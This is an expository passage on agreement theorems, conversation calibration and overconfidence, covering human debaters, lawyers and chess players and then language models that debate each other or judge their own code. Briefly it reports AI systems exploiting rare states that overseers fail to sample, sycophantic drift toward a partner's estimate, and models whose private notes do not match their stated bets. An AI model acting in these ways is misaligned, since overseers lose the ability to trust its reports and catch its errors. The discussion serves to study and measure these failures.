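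The first term is the more serious obstacle. If two agents each know 20 bits, there can be 2^40 states, so N²D is more than 4 trillion. With a common prior, Aaronson's limit doesn't depend on the number of states.

Nayebi's upper bound also can't hold for every pair of priors. He argues that as long as two agents disagree, one will soon hear an announcement that rules out a state. But suppose Anna and Ben have no private information, and Anna's prior gives her a 70% chance of winning while Ben's gives her 30%. Each would announce the same number in every state, so no announcement would rule out a state. They could repeat their numbers forever without finding a common prior. The bound therefore needs a further assumption, for example that the agents between them know enough to identify the true state. In that case, two agents with 20 bits each could also end the disagreement by exchanging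 all 40 bits, whatever their priors were.

Nayebi's lower bounds give the number of bits that agents need in the worst case, up to a constant factor. The bounds depend on ν, which measures how far apart the agents' priors are and is at most 1 in these results.

| Protocols covered | Bits needed in the worst case |
|---|---|
| All protocols | MN² log(1/ε) |
| Protocols that leave the agents' beliefs closer together than they started | MN²(ν + log(1/ε)) |
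| Protocols in which each bit shifts the odds by a limited factor and the agents first build a common prior in a particular way | MN²(Dν + log(1/ε)) |

With two agents and one task, the first bound is of the order of log(1/ε), the same as Aaronson's, so it doesn't narrow the gap he left open. The second is hardly higher, because ν can't exceed 1. Only the third grows with the number of states, and it applies to one way of building a common prior. It also holds only when the agents' knowledge links the states in a single chain with no loops, as in the five-signal game. It doesn't rule out a faster protocol that works differently.

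Nayebi concludes from the first bound that encoding "all human values" is inherently intractable, and that people will have to agree on a short list. The formula alone doesn't support such a strong conclusion. For 1,000 objectives, 100 agents and ε = 0.01, it gives about 66 million bits, or 8 megabytes, before the unknown constant. The requirement becomes unmanageable only if the number of objectives or agents is astronomical, such as one objective for every possible state. The lower bound also shows only that some sets of objectives and priors require this many bits. People whose values largely overlap might need far fewer.

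Reaching agreement takes much more work for bounded agents, and the noise in their messages accounts for the smaller part of the increase. In Aaronson's protocol the noise at most doubles the limit on messages, but a sampling tree has one level for each message, so its size grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. If Nayebi's agents used such trees while they looked for a common prior, their computation would grow exponentially with D. Two agents who know three bits each have up to 64 possible states between them, so N²D is 256. A tree with 256 levels and only two branches at each point has about 10^77 samples. A person could list the 64 states by hand, so here too the size of the figure comes more from the method than from the difficulty of agreeing.

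Nayebi also concludes, without relying on sampling trees, that bounded agents who can check only a limited sample from a large set of states will tend to miss rare states in which a mistake would be very harmful. A state with a probability of one in a million has only about a 0.1% chance of turning up in 1,000 random samples. Two agents could therefore agree closely on average and still disagree badly about those rare states. Nayebi calls it inevitable that AI systems will exploit such gaps somewhere when the set of states is large. He recommends that overseers concentrate on the states where safety is most at stake instead of sampling evenly, which works only if they can identify those states in advance.

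## Is being well calibrated enough for bounded reasoners to agree?

Ordinary calibration isn't enough. In the series where Ben's logical inductor could foresee every winner and Anna's stayed near 50%, both players were calibrated in the long run, yet their estimates remained about 50 points apart. Anna could have closed the gap by checking how often she won after each of Ben's statements. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) proves that two reasoners who both learn from the record this way will usually come to agree. The result needs neither a common prior nor the enormous computations of Aaronson's imitation Bayesians.

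### A doctor and a model

The main example is a doctor who consults a predictive model. The model was trained on data from far more patients than the doctor has seen, but the doctor notices things that are hard to enter into a computer, such as how a patient reacts to touch. A new patient arrives each day, and the two take turns giving the probability that, say, a treatment will work. The conversation ends when two successive probabilities are within ε of each other, and both then receive the outcome. The theorems hold for any sequence of patients, even one chosen by an adversary.

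The same set-up fits a series of contests. Anna and Ben both state estimates of Anna's chance, and they then observe who wins.

The model is conversation calibrated if, for every round k and every pair of numbers v and v′,

sum of (v − y) = 0,

where y is 1 if the treatment works and 0 if it doesn't, and the sum covers all the days on which the doctor said v′ in round k − 1 and the model replied v in round k. If the doctor says 40% and the model replies 70%, for instance, the treatment should work on 70% of such days. The doctor has to meet the same condition when replying to the model.

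A Bayesian with a correct prior automatically satisfies conversation calibration. Its estimates also meet a far stronger condition, which is that they are unbiased given the whole conversation so far. If both speakers round to the nearest 10%, each statement can take 11 values, so the first ten rounds could go in 11^10 ways, or about 26 billion. Conversation calibration involves only the last two statements, which have 121 combinations. A bounded reasoner can keep a table of results for each combination without imagining everything the partner might know.

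The observed outcomes also take the place of a common prior. If Anna always gives herself a 70% chance of winning and Ben always gives her 30%, her actual rate of winning can't match both, so at least one of them is not conversation calibrated and has to change their predictions.

### Correcting a player who overrates herself

Suppose Anna puts her chance of winning at 70% in each of 200 games. Ben has just put her chance at 40% in half of them and at 60% in the other half.

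| Ben's last estimate of Anna's chance | Anna's reply | Anna's wins in 100 games | Sum of (reply − outcome) | Corrected reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 70% | 50 | 20 | 50% |
| 60% | 70% | 60 | 10 | 60% |

Both sums should be zero, so Anna fails the condition. Ordinary recalibration would lower every 70% to 55%, her overall rate of winning, but that would still be 5 points too high after Ben says 40% and 5 points too low after he says 60%. The corrected replies in the table remove both errors. They reduce the excess from 0.3 to 0.1 in the games where Ben says 40%, and from 0.1 to zero where he says 60%.

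The partner's last statement matters even more if a speaker tends to echo it. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, describe a speaker whose real estimate is p and whose partner has just said q, but who reports

1/2 + c(p − 1/2) + λ(q − 1/2).

A value of c above 1 represents overconfidence, and a positive λ represents sycophancy, a pull towards whatever the partner said. If c = 1.5 and λ = 0.5, a report of 75% means the speaker's real estimate was 60% if the partner had just said 70%, but 73% if the partner had just said 30%. A listener can correct the report without knowing c or λ by using a long enough record of how often the event happened after each pair of reports.

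### Why calibrated partners come to agree

Collina and colleagues prove that if both parties are conversation calibrated, then on at least a 1 − δ share of days their statements come within ε of each other in at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds. Aaronson found the same limit for perfect Bayesians. The proof tracks the average squared error, (statement − outcome)² averaged.

1. Take all the days on which the model said 70% and the doctor replied 40%. Because the doctor is conversation calibrated, the treatment worked on 40% of them.
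2. If someone states the same number on a group of days, the average squared error is the variance of the outcomes plus the squared distance between that number and the true rate. By moving from 70% to 40%, the doctor has therefore reduced the average squared error on those days by 0.3², or 0.09.
3. On any day when the conversation continues, the last two statements were at least ε apart, so the latest reply brought a reduction of at least ε². If more than a δ share of days continue, the average over all days falls by more than δε² in that round.
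4. The average squared error is at most 1 at the start and can't fall below zero, so this can't happen more than 1/(δε²) times.

Aaronson's proof relies on the players' mean squared estimates rising towards an upper bound. This argument instead uses a squared error that falls towards a lower bound, and it replaces the prior with the record of outcomes. It also shows that talking improves accuracy, because the final statements have a lower average squared error than either party's opening statement.

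Real parties can be only approximately calibrated, and they need time to learn. Collina and colleagues show that 2/(ε²δ) rounds are enough for agreement once the number of days is at least on the order of 1/(ε⁶δ³). For ε = δ = 1/4, the constants in their proof make this about 3.6 billion days in the worst case. A "day" can be any case whose outcome soon becomes known, so a model that handles many cases might learn much faster than a doctor. Approximate calibration avoids the need for an impossible amount of computation, but the record it requires may still be too long to collect.

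### Turning any model into a calibrated partner

Collina and colleagues also give a procedure that makes any predictive model conversation-calibrated, whatever its partner says. In the first round, the model states its original prediction. In later rounds, a small program chooses the reply, with a separate program for each round and each narrow band of numbers the doctor might have just stated.

Each program tracks whether each probability on a fine scale has been too high or too low on balance. It then finds two neighbouring probabilities, where the lower has not been too high and the upper has not been too low, and outputs either one. Such a pair always exists because 0% can never be too high and 100% can never be too low. Over T days, the program's outputs differ from some perfectly calibrated sequence by at most 2√T + 1 in total, which after 10,000 days is an average of at most about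 0.02 per output.

The procedure takes little computation, but it uses the model's own evidence about the patient only in the first round. After that, its replies depend on the doctor's last number and on past outcomes. If the doctor is already calibrated, the model will tend to repeat roughly what the doctor just said. They will agree, but the model's evidence will affect the answer only if the doctor took account of its opening prediction.

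Shi and colleagues tested a more flexible correction on pairs of language-model agents. Each agent saw half of a maze, and the two took turns giving probabilities for the next move. For three of the four OpenAI models tested, exchanging uncorrected probabilities worked no better than just naming a move. They then fitted a correction on 100 mazes, using each agent's stated probabilities and its partner's previous ones. On 30 other mazes, the average success rate after four rounds at least doubled for every model.

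Part of this gain had little to do with sharing uncertainty. The correct move was down or right 97% of the time, so the correction could help just by giving less weight to "up" and "left". For GPT-5.4-nano, a crude rule that replaced any prediction of "up" or "left" with an even chance of "down" or "right" did about as well as the full correction. For GPT-5, the full correction did slightly better than this rule.

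### Exchanging recommendations

A doctor may prefer to name a treatment rather than a probability, so Collina and colleagues consider conversations in which each party states only the action it thinks best. The parties agree when each thinks the other's recommendation is within ε of the best, on a scale from 0 to 1. They must also be calibrated for each pair of successive recommendations.

They then agree within about 1/(εδ) rounds on at least a 1 − δ share of days. When ε = δ = 1/4, that is 16 rounds instead of 64. The limit is lower because each reply that continues the conversation raises the average benefit by at least ε, whereas a numerical reply is guaranteed to lower the squared error by only ε². However, both parties must judge actions by the same goals, so the result could apply to two advisers helping Anna, but not to Anna and Ben choosing moves against each other.

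Faster agreement can also mean that less information gets through. In an example based on Shi and colleagues' paper, three fair coin tosses give the numbers b₁, b₂ and b₃, each +1 or −1, and Anna's chance of winning is

0.5 + 0.2b₁ + 0.15b₁b₂ + 0.1b₁b₂b₃.

Her first adviser sees b₁ and b₃, and her second sees b₂. Suppose b₂ is −1 and the others are +1. If the advisers exchange probabilities, the first says 70%, the second replies 55%, and the first, who can now work out b₂, says 45%, which is correct. If they only name the likelier winner, they agree on Anna at once and stay with her however long they talk, even though Ben is the favourite. Over all possible tosses, advisers who only name a winner pick the wrong favourite a quarter of the time.

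### Agreeing and knowing nothing

Even exact probabilities can convey nothing useful, as the coin-matching game showed. Computer scientists usually describe that game using two independent fair bits, x and y. Anna sees only x, Ben sees only y, and they want to predict x XOR y, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are the same. Both say 1/2 and are perfectly conversation calibrated, but their average squared error is 1/4, the same as for someone who sees neither bit.

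Bedaywi and colleagues use a larger version as their example of players agreeing on a nearly worthless action. Each player holds a random number from 0 to 999, and the correct action is to name the last three digits of the sum. Neither number alone gives any clue to the answer.

### When agreement implies accuracy

Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021), in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, looked for conditions under which perfect Bayesians who agree must also be close to the estimate they would give after sharing everything. Their condition, called rectangle substitutes, requires the two sides' information to be substitutes rather than complements. This means that learning what Anna knows reduces the expected squared error no more for someone who already has Ben's information than for someone who doesn't. This must remain true however much a conversation has narrowed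 down what each side might have seen.

Two people who have read the same report satisfy this condition, because the second person's information adds nothing to the first's. The game with two hidden numbers also satisfies it, because learning Alice's number reduces the expected squared error by 1/16 whether or not you know Bob's. The XOR example fails it badly, because learning x reduces the error by 1/4 for someone who knows y and not at all for someone who doesn't.

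Frongillo and colleagues prove that if the substitutes condition holds and the expected squared gap between the two estimates is at most 4ε, then each estimate's expected squared distance from the fully informed one is at most 10ε^(1/3). This is because, when the scale from 0 to 1 is divided into short intervals, close estimates usually fall in the same one, so Ben would learn little from hearing which interval Anna's is in. Within that interval, the rest of Anna's evidence can move her estimate only slightly. Under the substitutes condition, that evidence would on average move Ben's estimate no more than hers.

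The guarantee is weak unless the estimates are extremely close. The expected squared distance cannot exceed 1/4, so the theorem is informative only when the typical gap between the estimates is below about 0.8 percentage points. To ensure a typical error of at most 10 points, the gap would have to be about 0.006 points. *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (2022) gives a simpler bound by measuring information in bits. If n people's pieces of information are substitutes, and no one person could add more than ε bits to what the conversation has revealed, then at most nε bits remain hidden.

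Many contests probably fail the substitutes condition. For example, whether a surprise attack succeeds depends on whether the defender has prepared for that particular attack, so the two sides' plans are complements, like the bits in the XOR example. Comparing the strength of two poker hands, by contrast, is somewhat like the game with two hidden numbers.

### Using one's own evidence throughout

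Collina, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Prediction*, proved a result about accuracy that requires neither substitutes nor a prior. Each party has a family of simple prediction rules, such as all linear functions of its own evidence up to a certain size. On the days when any given pair of successive statements was made, the party that spoke second must have been at least as accurate as every rule in its family. This requirement is stronger than conversation calibration, and a party can't meet it by echoing its partner when its own evidence would improve the prediction.

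The theorem also needs a weak-learning condition. Whenever some rule that uses both parties' evidence beats a constant prediction, some rule that uses only one party's evidence must also beat it, if only slightly. Linear rules satisfy this condition. In the long run, the final predictions are then on average at least as accurate as the best linear rule that uses both parties' evidence, even though neither party reveals its evidence.

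The proof shows that there is a round in which neither party's rules could improve the predictions. No joint rule could do better on the days that share a given prediction in that round, because otherwise, by the weak-learning condition, one of the parties would also have a rule that did better on those days. The final predictions are at least as accurate as those in that round.

The XOR example doesn't contradict this theorem, because the best linear rule for XOR is to say 1/2 every time, so the guarantee holds but is useless. If the joint rules could also multiply the two bits, one of them would predict XOR perfectly while neither party alone could do better than always saying 1/2, so the weak-learning condition would fail. The theorem therefore works well when the two sides' evidence can be added together, but not when the meaning of one side's evidence depends on the other's. Bedaywi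 and colleagues' method requires only that some short conversation leads to a good decision. XOR meets this requirement because the players can exchange their bits.

### One-off contests and dishonest reports

Conversation calibration needs repeated cases with known outcomes. A doctor who sees thousands of patients may have enough of them, but two countries don't fight enough wars. In some disputes, agreement also prevents the outcome from being observed. Litigants who agree about their chances usually settle, so nobody learns who would have won at trial. Collina and colleagues extend their result to a single conversation, but only for perfect Bayesians with a common prior. Such a conversation ends in agreement within 3/(ε²δ) rounds with probability at least 1 − δ.

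Even in a long series, the guarantee covers most cases but not all. If δ is 5%, the parties may still disagree in one case out of 20, and those could be the cases with the highest stakes.

The theorems also assume that both parties report their real estimates. This is reasonable for a doctor working with a medical model, but opponents often have no reason to be honest. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* assumes good faith, while *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) studies advisers who pursue their own aims. A calibrated player has some protection against a habitual liar. If Ben puts Anna's chance of winning at 10% before every game, she will learn to ignore him, and her own estimates will stay accurate although the two never agree. But Ben could report honestly in hundreds of low-stakes games and lie only in the most important one, since a single lie would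 hardly show in his record.

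## Do people on opposite sides both expect to win?

In most contests that researchers have measured, the chances of winning that opposing sides give themselves add up to more than 100%. Estimates of the average excess range from about 6 to about 25 percentage points. Part of the excess comes from bias in one's own favour, but people also fail to consider what an opponent's willingness to fight reveals.

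### Debaters

In *A Test of Confidence Enhanced Performance*, Meer and Van Wesep compared US college debaters' predictions for their debates with the results. The debaters were overconfident on average, so the average excess was positive if both sides answered in equal numbers.

Experienced debaters were still overconfident, but their predictions were more accurate. For example, a debater might learn to predict an 85% chance of winning against weak opponents and a 45% chance against strong ones, but still be 15 points too high each time.

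These predictions mix confidence in one's own skill with confidence in one's side of the question. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021) measured confidence in one's side separately by surveying 473 debaters at four international competitions. The organisers assigned sides at random, and debaters then had 15 minutes to prepare. Just before each debate, the researchers asked every debater how likely it was that teams arguing for the motion would win at least half of the other debates being held on it at the same time. They paid for accurate answers.

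Debaters about to argue for the motion gave answers 5.9 points higher, on average, than those about to argue against it. Both groups were estimating the chance of the same event, so the gap is the excess, about 0.06. The groups differed by a similar amount, 7.2 points, in their beliefs about relevant facts, such as the share of UK citizens who thought that Europe's passport-free Schengen Area did the UK more harm than good.

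A random assignment gives no information about which side is stronger. Debaters find arguments for their assigned side as they prepare, but a perfect reasoner would have expected to find some for either side, so wouldn't become more confident on average. The assignment must therefore have caused an error. Schwardmann and colleagues attribute part of it to debaters looking mainly for arguments on their own side and then failing to allow for this. A chess player who examines her own attacks first and runs out of time makes a similar mistake.

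Hearing the other side for an hour didn't narrow the gap. At the two online competitions, where the researchers asked the question again after each debate, the gap was 6.9 points before and 7.9 points after, a rise that could easily be chance. The debaters had been listening, since they could think of 25% more arguments for their opponents afterward.

Experience made no clear difference to the gap in confidence, although it roughly halved the gap in factual beliefs. When the researchers raised the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50, the gap in confidence fell from 9 points to 5, but this could also be due to chance. The competitions' judges knew about the bias, and at the online competitions they predicted an average gap of 7.7 points, close to the actual 7.2.

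### Trials and war games

In 1993, George Loewenstein and colleagues had 160 people negotiate as the plaintiff or the defendant in an imaginary lawsuit. According to Schwardmann and colleagues, who reviewed such experiments, the plaintiffs expected the judge to award $14,527 more than the defendants did. Both sides could accept a settlement only if a trial would cost them at least that much combined.

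In an experiment by Linda Babcock and colleagues (1995), the two sides' predictions were further apart if people learned their roles before reading the case than if they learned them afterwards. The facts were the same either way, so knowing one's role must affect how one reads the evidence. A later replication found a smaller but still sizeable effect.

Practising lawyers are overconfident too. In *Insightful or Wishful* (2010), Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues asked 481 US lawyers with cases set for trial to name a minimum goal and estimate their chance of achieving it. The lawyers met their goals less often than they expected, and those with more experience were no better calibrated. We can't calculate an excess from these estimates, because opposing lawyers can both meet their minimum goals. For example, if the plaintiff's lawyer wants an award of at least $40,000 and the defendant's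 lawyer wants one of at most $60,000, an award of $50,000 meets both goals.

Dominic Johnson and colleagues (2006) found that people playing war games overestimated how well they would do, and that the more overconfident players were more likely to attack. Unlike historians of war, the researchers could also observe players who never fought. But they didn't assign confidence at random, so something else could explain the link with attacking. Men, for example, were both more overconfident and more aggressive than women.

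### Players who know their ratings

Debaters and lawyers may simply lack good information about their own ability, but tournament chess players have plenty. After each event, a chess organisation updates and publishes their Elo ratings, which summarise their results and predict how they will score against each other. The players also see the same board, as the psychologist Patrick Heck pointed out to APS Observer, in *Is Overconfidence Avoidable?*

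*Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback* (Heck, Benjamin and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 3,388 chess players who had played in tournaments for almost 19 years on average. The players thought their true ability was, on average, 89 points above their rating. By the standard Elo formula, a player with an 89-point advantage should score about 62.5%, counting a draw as half a win. If two equally rated players each thought they had this advantage over the other, their expected scores would add up to 1.25, an excess of 0.25. UCLA Anderson Review's *Unflattering Facts Don't Dent Positive Self-Assessments* reports that average-rated players expected to win six games in ten against an equally rated opponent, which would give an excess of 0.2.

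Some of these claims could have been right, because a rating can lag behind a player who is improving. But a year later, only 11.3% of the overconfident players had reached the rating they claimed to deserve. The lowest-rated players overestimated themselves the most, and the top-rated players were calibrated.

Financial incentives don't remove the bias either. Park and Santos-Pinto (2010), in *Overconfidence in Tournaments*, asked players at two poker tournaments and one chess tournament to predict what percentage of the field they would beat, and paid them for accuracy. Accurate predictions from everyone in a tournament would average about 50%, which is the averaging test for a contest with many players. Poker players overestimated their position by 7 to 10 percentage points and chess players by 6 to 7. The poker players' predictions were no better than random guesses. The chess players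 did better than that, but could have improved their predictions by using what they knew about their opponents, whose ratings the organisers had posted at the door.

In *Unskilled and optimistic*, competitive bridge players made overconfident predictions before each session, even after repeated feedback. They knew how good they were relative to the others and remembered their past results without bias, but this evidently didn't stop them from expecting to do better in the next session.

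### What an opponent's acceptance reveals

In a laboratory, an experimenter can remove any doubt about skill by setting a bet's odds and explaining them to both players. If people still accept bets that the no-bet theorem rules out, they may not be considering why the opponent is accepting. In 2005, the economists Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin modeled this mistake in a theory called cursed equilibrium. A fully cursed player knows how often the opponent accepts, but treats that decision as unrelated to the opponent's private information.

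In the five-signal bet, a fully cursed Anna accepts whenever her own information gives her better than even odds, and so does Ben. They bet at signals 2, 3 and 4. At signal 3 each claims a 2/3 chance of winning, and at signals 2 and 4 one claims 2/3 and the other 5/9. Their claimed chances add up to more than 1 every time they bet, by an average of 0.24. Over all five signals, including those at which one of them refuses, the excess averages zero. Both players are overconfident about the bets they make, even though neither has overrated their ability or misread a signal.

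Eyster and Rabin also allow for partly cursed players, who give weight χ to the mistaken view and 1 − χ to the correct one. If χ is above 9/11 (about 0.82), Anna and Ben bet as fully cursed players would. If it is lower, Anna refuses when she knows only that the signal is 1 or 2, and Ben refuses when he knows only that it is 4 or 5. They then bet only at signal 3, where the odds are even.

Doron Sonsino, Ido Erev and Sharon Gilat (2002) found that people often accepted zero-sum bets of this kind. Erev, Gilat-Yihyie and colleagues (2015) found in *On loss aversion, level-1 reasoning, and betting* that people also bet often in games where the two players together lose money. Researchers usually attribute bad bets to limited reasoning and refusals of good bets to loss aversion, the tendency to dislike losses more than one likes equal gains. Erev and colleagues argue that these two explanations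 together are inadequate.

A player might also bet because they think they have reasoned more carefully than the opponent. Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer (2009), in *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies*, model players with "downward looking" beliefs, who underestimate how closely other people's choices follow the payoffs. They found evidence of such beliefs in some of their experimental games. This overconfidence persists even when everyone knows the odds, and it makes betting hard to interpret, because a cursed player and one who feels cleverer than the opponent may accept the same bet.

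Overconfidence and cursedness push players in opposite directions in Juan Carrillo and Thomas Palfrey's compromise game (2009), which helps to separate the two. Each player privately learns their own strength and chooses to fight or compromise. If either fights, the stronger player gets a high payoff and the weaker player gets a low one. If both compromise, each gets something in between.

Suppose strengths are random numbers from 0 to 100, the winner of a fight gets $10, the loser gets nothing, and a compromise gives each player $5. If everyone with a strength below 40 compromised, a player with a strength of 39 would do better to fight. That player's choice matters only when the opponent has chosen to compromise, and an opponent who compromises is almost certainly weaker. The same argument then applies to a player with a strength of 38, and so on down, so in equilibrium everyone fights.

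A fully cursed player ignores what the opponent's compromise reveals, and so compromises whenever their own strength is below 50. An overconfident player would fight more readily. Carrillo and Palfrey observed frequent compromise and little learning, which fits a failure of inference much better than overconfidence. Cursed players who compromise give themselves, on average, a 25% chance of winning a fight. Their two estimates therefore sum to 0.5 on average, an excess of −0.5. Both sides of a compromise can thus expect to lose a fight because of the same mistake that makes both sides of a bet expect to win.

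Lawyers may make this mistake too. If a case is heading for trial, the other side has so far preferred a trial to the settlement on offer. A lawyer who reads their own file without bias, but ignores this evidence about the opponent's file, will still be overconfident.

### Could the confidence be rational?

Benoît and Dubra's drivers were rational but looked overconfident, and the difficulty of a task can produce the same illusion. Suppose Anna and Ben take a quiz without knowing in advance how hard it is, and both find it easy. Each knows they did well but can only guess how the other did, so both can reasonably expect to win. If both find it hard, both can reasonably expect to lose. The average excess is zero over a representative mixture of quizzes, but a psychologist who sets only easy quizzes will find a positive excess.

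Real people show this pattern. In *Are People Excessive or Judicious in Their Egocentrism?*, Windschitl, Rose and colleagues (2008) describe how people judge their chances of winning mainly from their own situation, which makes them too optimistic when conditions are easy for everyone and too pessimistic when conditions are hard. Windschitl and colleagues suggest that this habit may be partly rational, because people have more reliable information about themselves than about others. That defence is weaker if everyone knows beforehand that a quiz is easy, since an easy quiz helps the opponent just as much.

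Some experiments find no general bias. Park and Santos-Pinto cite a study by Jeremy Clark and Lana Friesen in which people overestimated their relative performance in 3 of 12 sessions, underestimated it in 2 and showed no bias in the other 7.

Randomly assigning sides is the best protection against this objection, because rational inference can't create an average gap between two groups that started out alike. The chess study lacks this protection, but its players had years of results to learn from, and their ratings a year later mostly didn't support their claims.

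Confident people are also more likely to enter contests, but this selection alone doesn't explain the results for debaters or poker players. If forecasters are accurate, their errors average zero in any group selected by something they already knew, and entrants know that they have entered. However, they also need to remember that everyone else chose to enter. In a 1999 experiment by Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo, too many people entered a market where profits depended on skill, especially when they had known this before they volunteered. The entrants forgot that their rivals had volunteered for the same reason, a mistake Camerer and Lovallo called reference-group neglect. A cursed bettor similarly forgets why the opponent wants to bet.

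### When does overconfidence pay?

Overconfidence might persist because it helps people win. Meer and Van Wesep tested Olivier Compte and Andrew Postlewaite's theory that confidence improves performance, so a moderate bias can help more than the resulting bad decisions hurt. They found that the bias survives experience, which fits the theory but could also mean that debaters fail to learn. Schwardmann and colleagues have more direct evidence, since debaters whose beliefs happened to match their assigned side scored higher. In a zero-sum contest, though, confidence can raise one side's chances of winning only by lowering the other's, and if it helps both sides equally, their chances don't change.

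Dominic Johnson and James Fowler proposed another explanation in 2011. In their model, two rivals each decide whether to claim a resource. If only one claims it, that rival gets it without a fight, but if both do, they fight, which harms both, and the stronger one wins. Each claims the resource only if it believes it is stronger, but it can misjudge the other's strength. Overconfidence spreads through the population when the resource is valuable enough relative to the harm from fighting.

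Suppose the resource is worth $100, a fight costs each side $20, and Anna has a 40% chance of being stronger than Ben. If she judges her chances correctly, she makes no claim and gets nothing. If she is overconfident and claims the resource, she gets $100 when Ben stays out. Even if Ben always fights, she gets 0.4 × $100 − $20 = $20 on average. If Ben always fought and a fight cost each side $50, she would lose $10 on average.

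Anna needs overconfidence here only because the model's rule is crude. If she compared expected payoffs instead of asking whether she was stronger, she would claim the resource even with an accurate estimate of 40%. Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman (2011), in *Fortune Favours the Bold*, also found advantages for overconfidence in a computer simulation of war. But a bias that benefits a bold state facing timid neighbours is much less useful when the neighbours are bold too, because their competing claims then lead to fights that harm both sides.

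## Do language models on opposite sides both expect to win?

Language models on opposite sides both expect to win, at least in the experiment that has tested this most directly. When Prasad and Nguyen had ten models debate each other in 2025, the average excess (the amount by which the two sides' probabilities of winning add up to more than 1) rose from 0.46 in the opening bets to 0.67 by the end of the debates.

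### Four sets of sixty debates

The models included OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and o3-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. They debated six policy motions adapted from the World Schools Debating Championships, which Prasad and Nguyen had reworded so that each side had something definite to prove. Each debate had three rounds. Both models wrote their opening speeches at the same time, without seeing each other's. In the rebuttal and final rounds, each could read all the earlier speeches, but not the one its opponent was writing. After every speech, each model privately placed a bet from 0 to 100 on its own victory and explained the bet in notes its opponent couldn't see.

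In the first 60 debates, different models faced each other. In the other three sets of 60, the researchers had each model debate a copy of itself and told it that its opponent was equally capable. In one of these sets they also told the models that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, and in another they showed each side the other's bets.

| Debates | Average opening bet | Average closing bet | Opening excess | Closing excess | Both sides above 75% at the end |
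|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 83.3% | 0.46 | 0.67 | 61.7% |
| Copies | 64.1% | 75.2% | 0.28 | 0.50 | 35.0% |
| Copies told "exactly 50%" | 50.0% | 57.1% | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0% |
| Copies with public bets | 63.5% | 74.2% | 0.27 | 0.48 | 33.3% |

The average excess is twice the average bet minus one, because both sides placed the same number of bets. (The paper's summary row gives 72.92% as the average opening bet across all four sets, but that is the figure for the first set alone. The four sets average 62.6%.)

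All ten models were overconfident against other models, with average opening bets ranging from 65% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 79% for a small DeepSeek reasoning model. The 50.0% average in the third set makes the models look more accurate than they were, because some bet too high and others too low. GPT-4o mini averaged 57% and Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 36%.

In another run, models were given a "red-team" prompt to look for reasons they might lose. Their bets rose by only about 3 points over the debate, compared with 7 to 11 points in the four main sets.

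### Could the models have been right?

Private information can't explain an average opening bet above 50%. It could make both sides of a single debate confident at the start, for example if both have written strong speeches and neither has read the other's.

Private information explains even less of the closing bets. By then each model has read two of its opponent's three speeches, so the two sides know nearly the same things. In the agreement theorems, sharing information brings two players' estimates together, but here the excess grew as the models shared more. A Bayesian debater could become more confident after reading a weak rebuttal, but its opponent should become less confident by the same amount, so the average bet shouldn't rise.

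Two different models might both expect to win because they have different priors, or because each has little idea how good its opponent is, like a person who finds a quiz easy and doesn't know that everyone else did too. Neither excuse works well for debates between copies that know they are evenly matched. The copies' opening bets were 9 points lower, so misjudging the opponent may explain part of the excess between different models, but an excess of 0.28 remained between copies.

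The set with public bets comes closest to the conditions of Aumann's theorem. Two copies of the same model announced their estimates, and each could see when the other also expected to win. Ideal players would have treated this as evidence against their own estimates. But the models' bets rose by almost 11 points, about as much as when bets were private.

The opposition won 43 of the 60 debates between different models, so 50% wasn't the right estimate for either side. Debaters who knew this could have bet 72 as the opposition and 28 as the proposition, but these bets still average 50. The same advantage might have made it wrong to tell copies that each side had exactly a 50% chance. A panel of six AI judges chose the winners and didn't always agree, and the debates between copies had no judges. None of this affects the averaging test, which doesn't use the results.

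The bets are a bigger weakness. The researchers told the models to think of them as dollar amounts, but a stake isn't a probability. Someone who doesn't mind risk and has a 60% chance of winning an even-money bet should stake the full $100, not $60. Still, the models seem to have used the scale mostly for probabilities. For example, o3-mini opened with a bet of exactly 50 in every debate where it was told it had a 50% chance of winning.

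Fewer than half of the private notes contained a number to check the bet against. Where they did, the number didn't match the bet in 9% of cases between different models, 18% between copies, and 20% between copies with public bets. In most of the mismatches with public bets, the bet was higher than the notes supported. The mismatches are a reason to be careful about treating a model's written reasoning as the real source of its bet, but they are too rare to explain an average excess of nearly 0.5.

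### Has the effect shrunk?

All ten models date from before mid-2025, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the experiment with 2026 models. But researchers have measured how confident newer models are in other kinds of debate and about their own work.

In some of these debates, the models cooperate to find the right answer, so both can end up correct, but their confidence still tends to rise. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), two models debated questions about cause and effect. A model that defended its answer against criticism didn't become less confident, and one that changed its answer usually became much more confident. In 577 cases, though, the debate corrected the first model when it was wrong with over 90% confidence. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that confidence rose by 10.5 points, to about 90%, in discussions that ended with a wrong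 answer, and by only 5.5 points in those that ended with a right one.

*Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025) studied debates about moral questions and measured the probabilities that models assigned to their chosen answers while generating them, rather than the numbers that models write down. These probabilities also rose, whether or not the model changed its answer. Some of the rise could be simple consistency, because by the last turn the transcript contains the model's earlier answers.

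In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 difficult software problems. A second copy of each model then read the proposed solution and estimated the chance that it worked. The average estimate was 73% for GPT-5.2 Codex, which solved 35% of the problems, 77% for Gemini 3 Pro, which solved 22%, and 61% for Claude Opus 4.5, which solved 27%.

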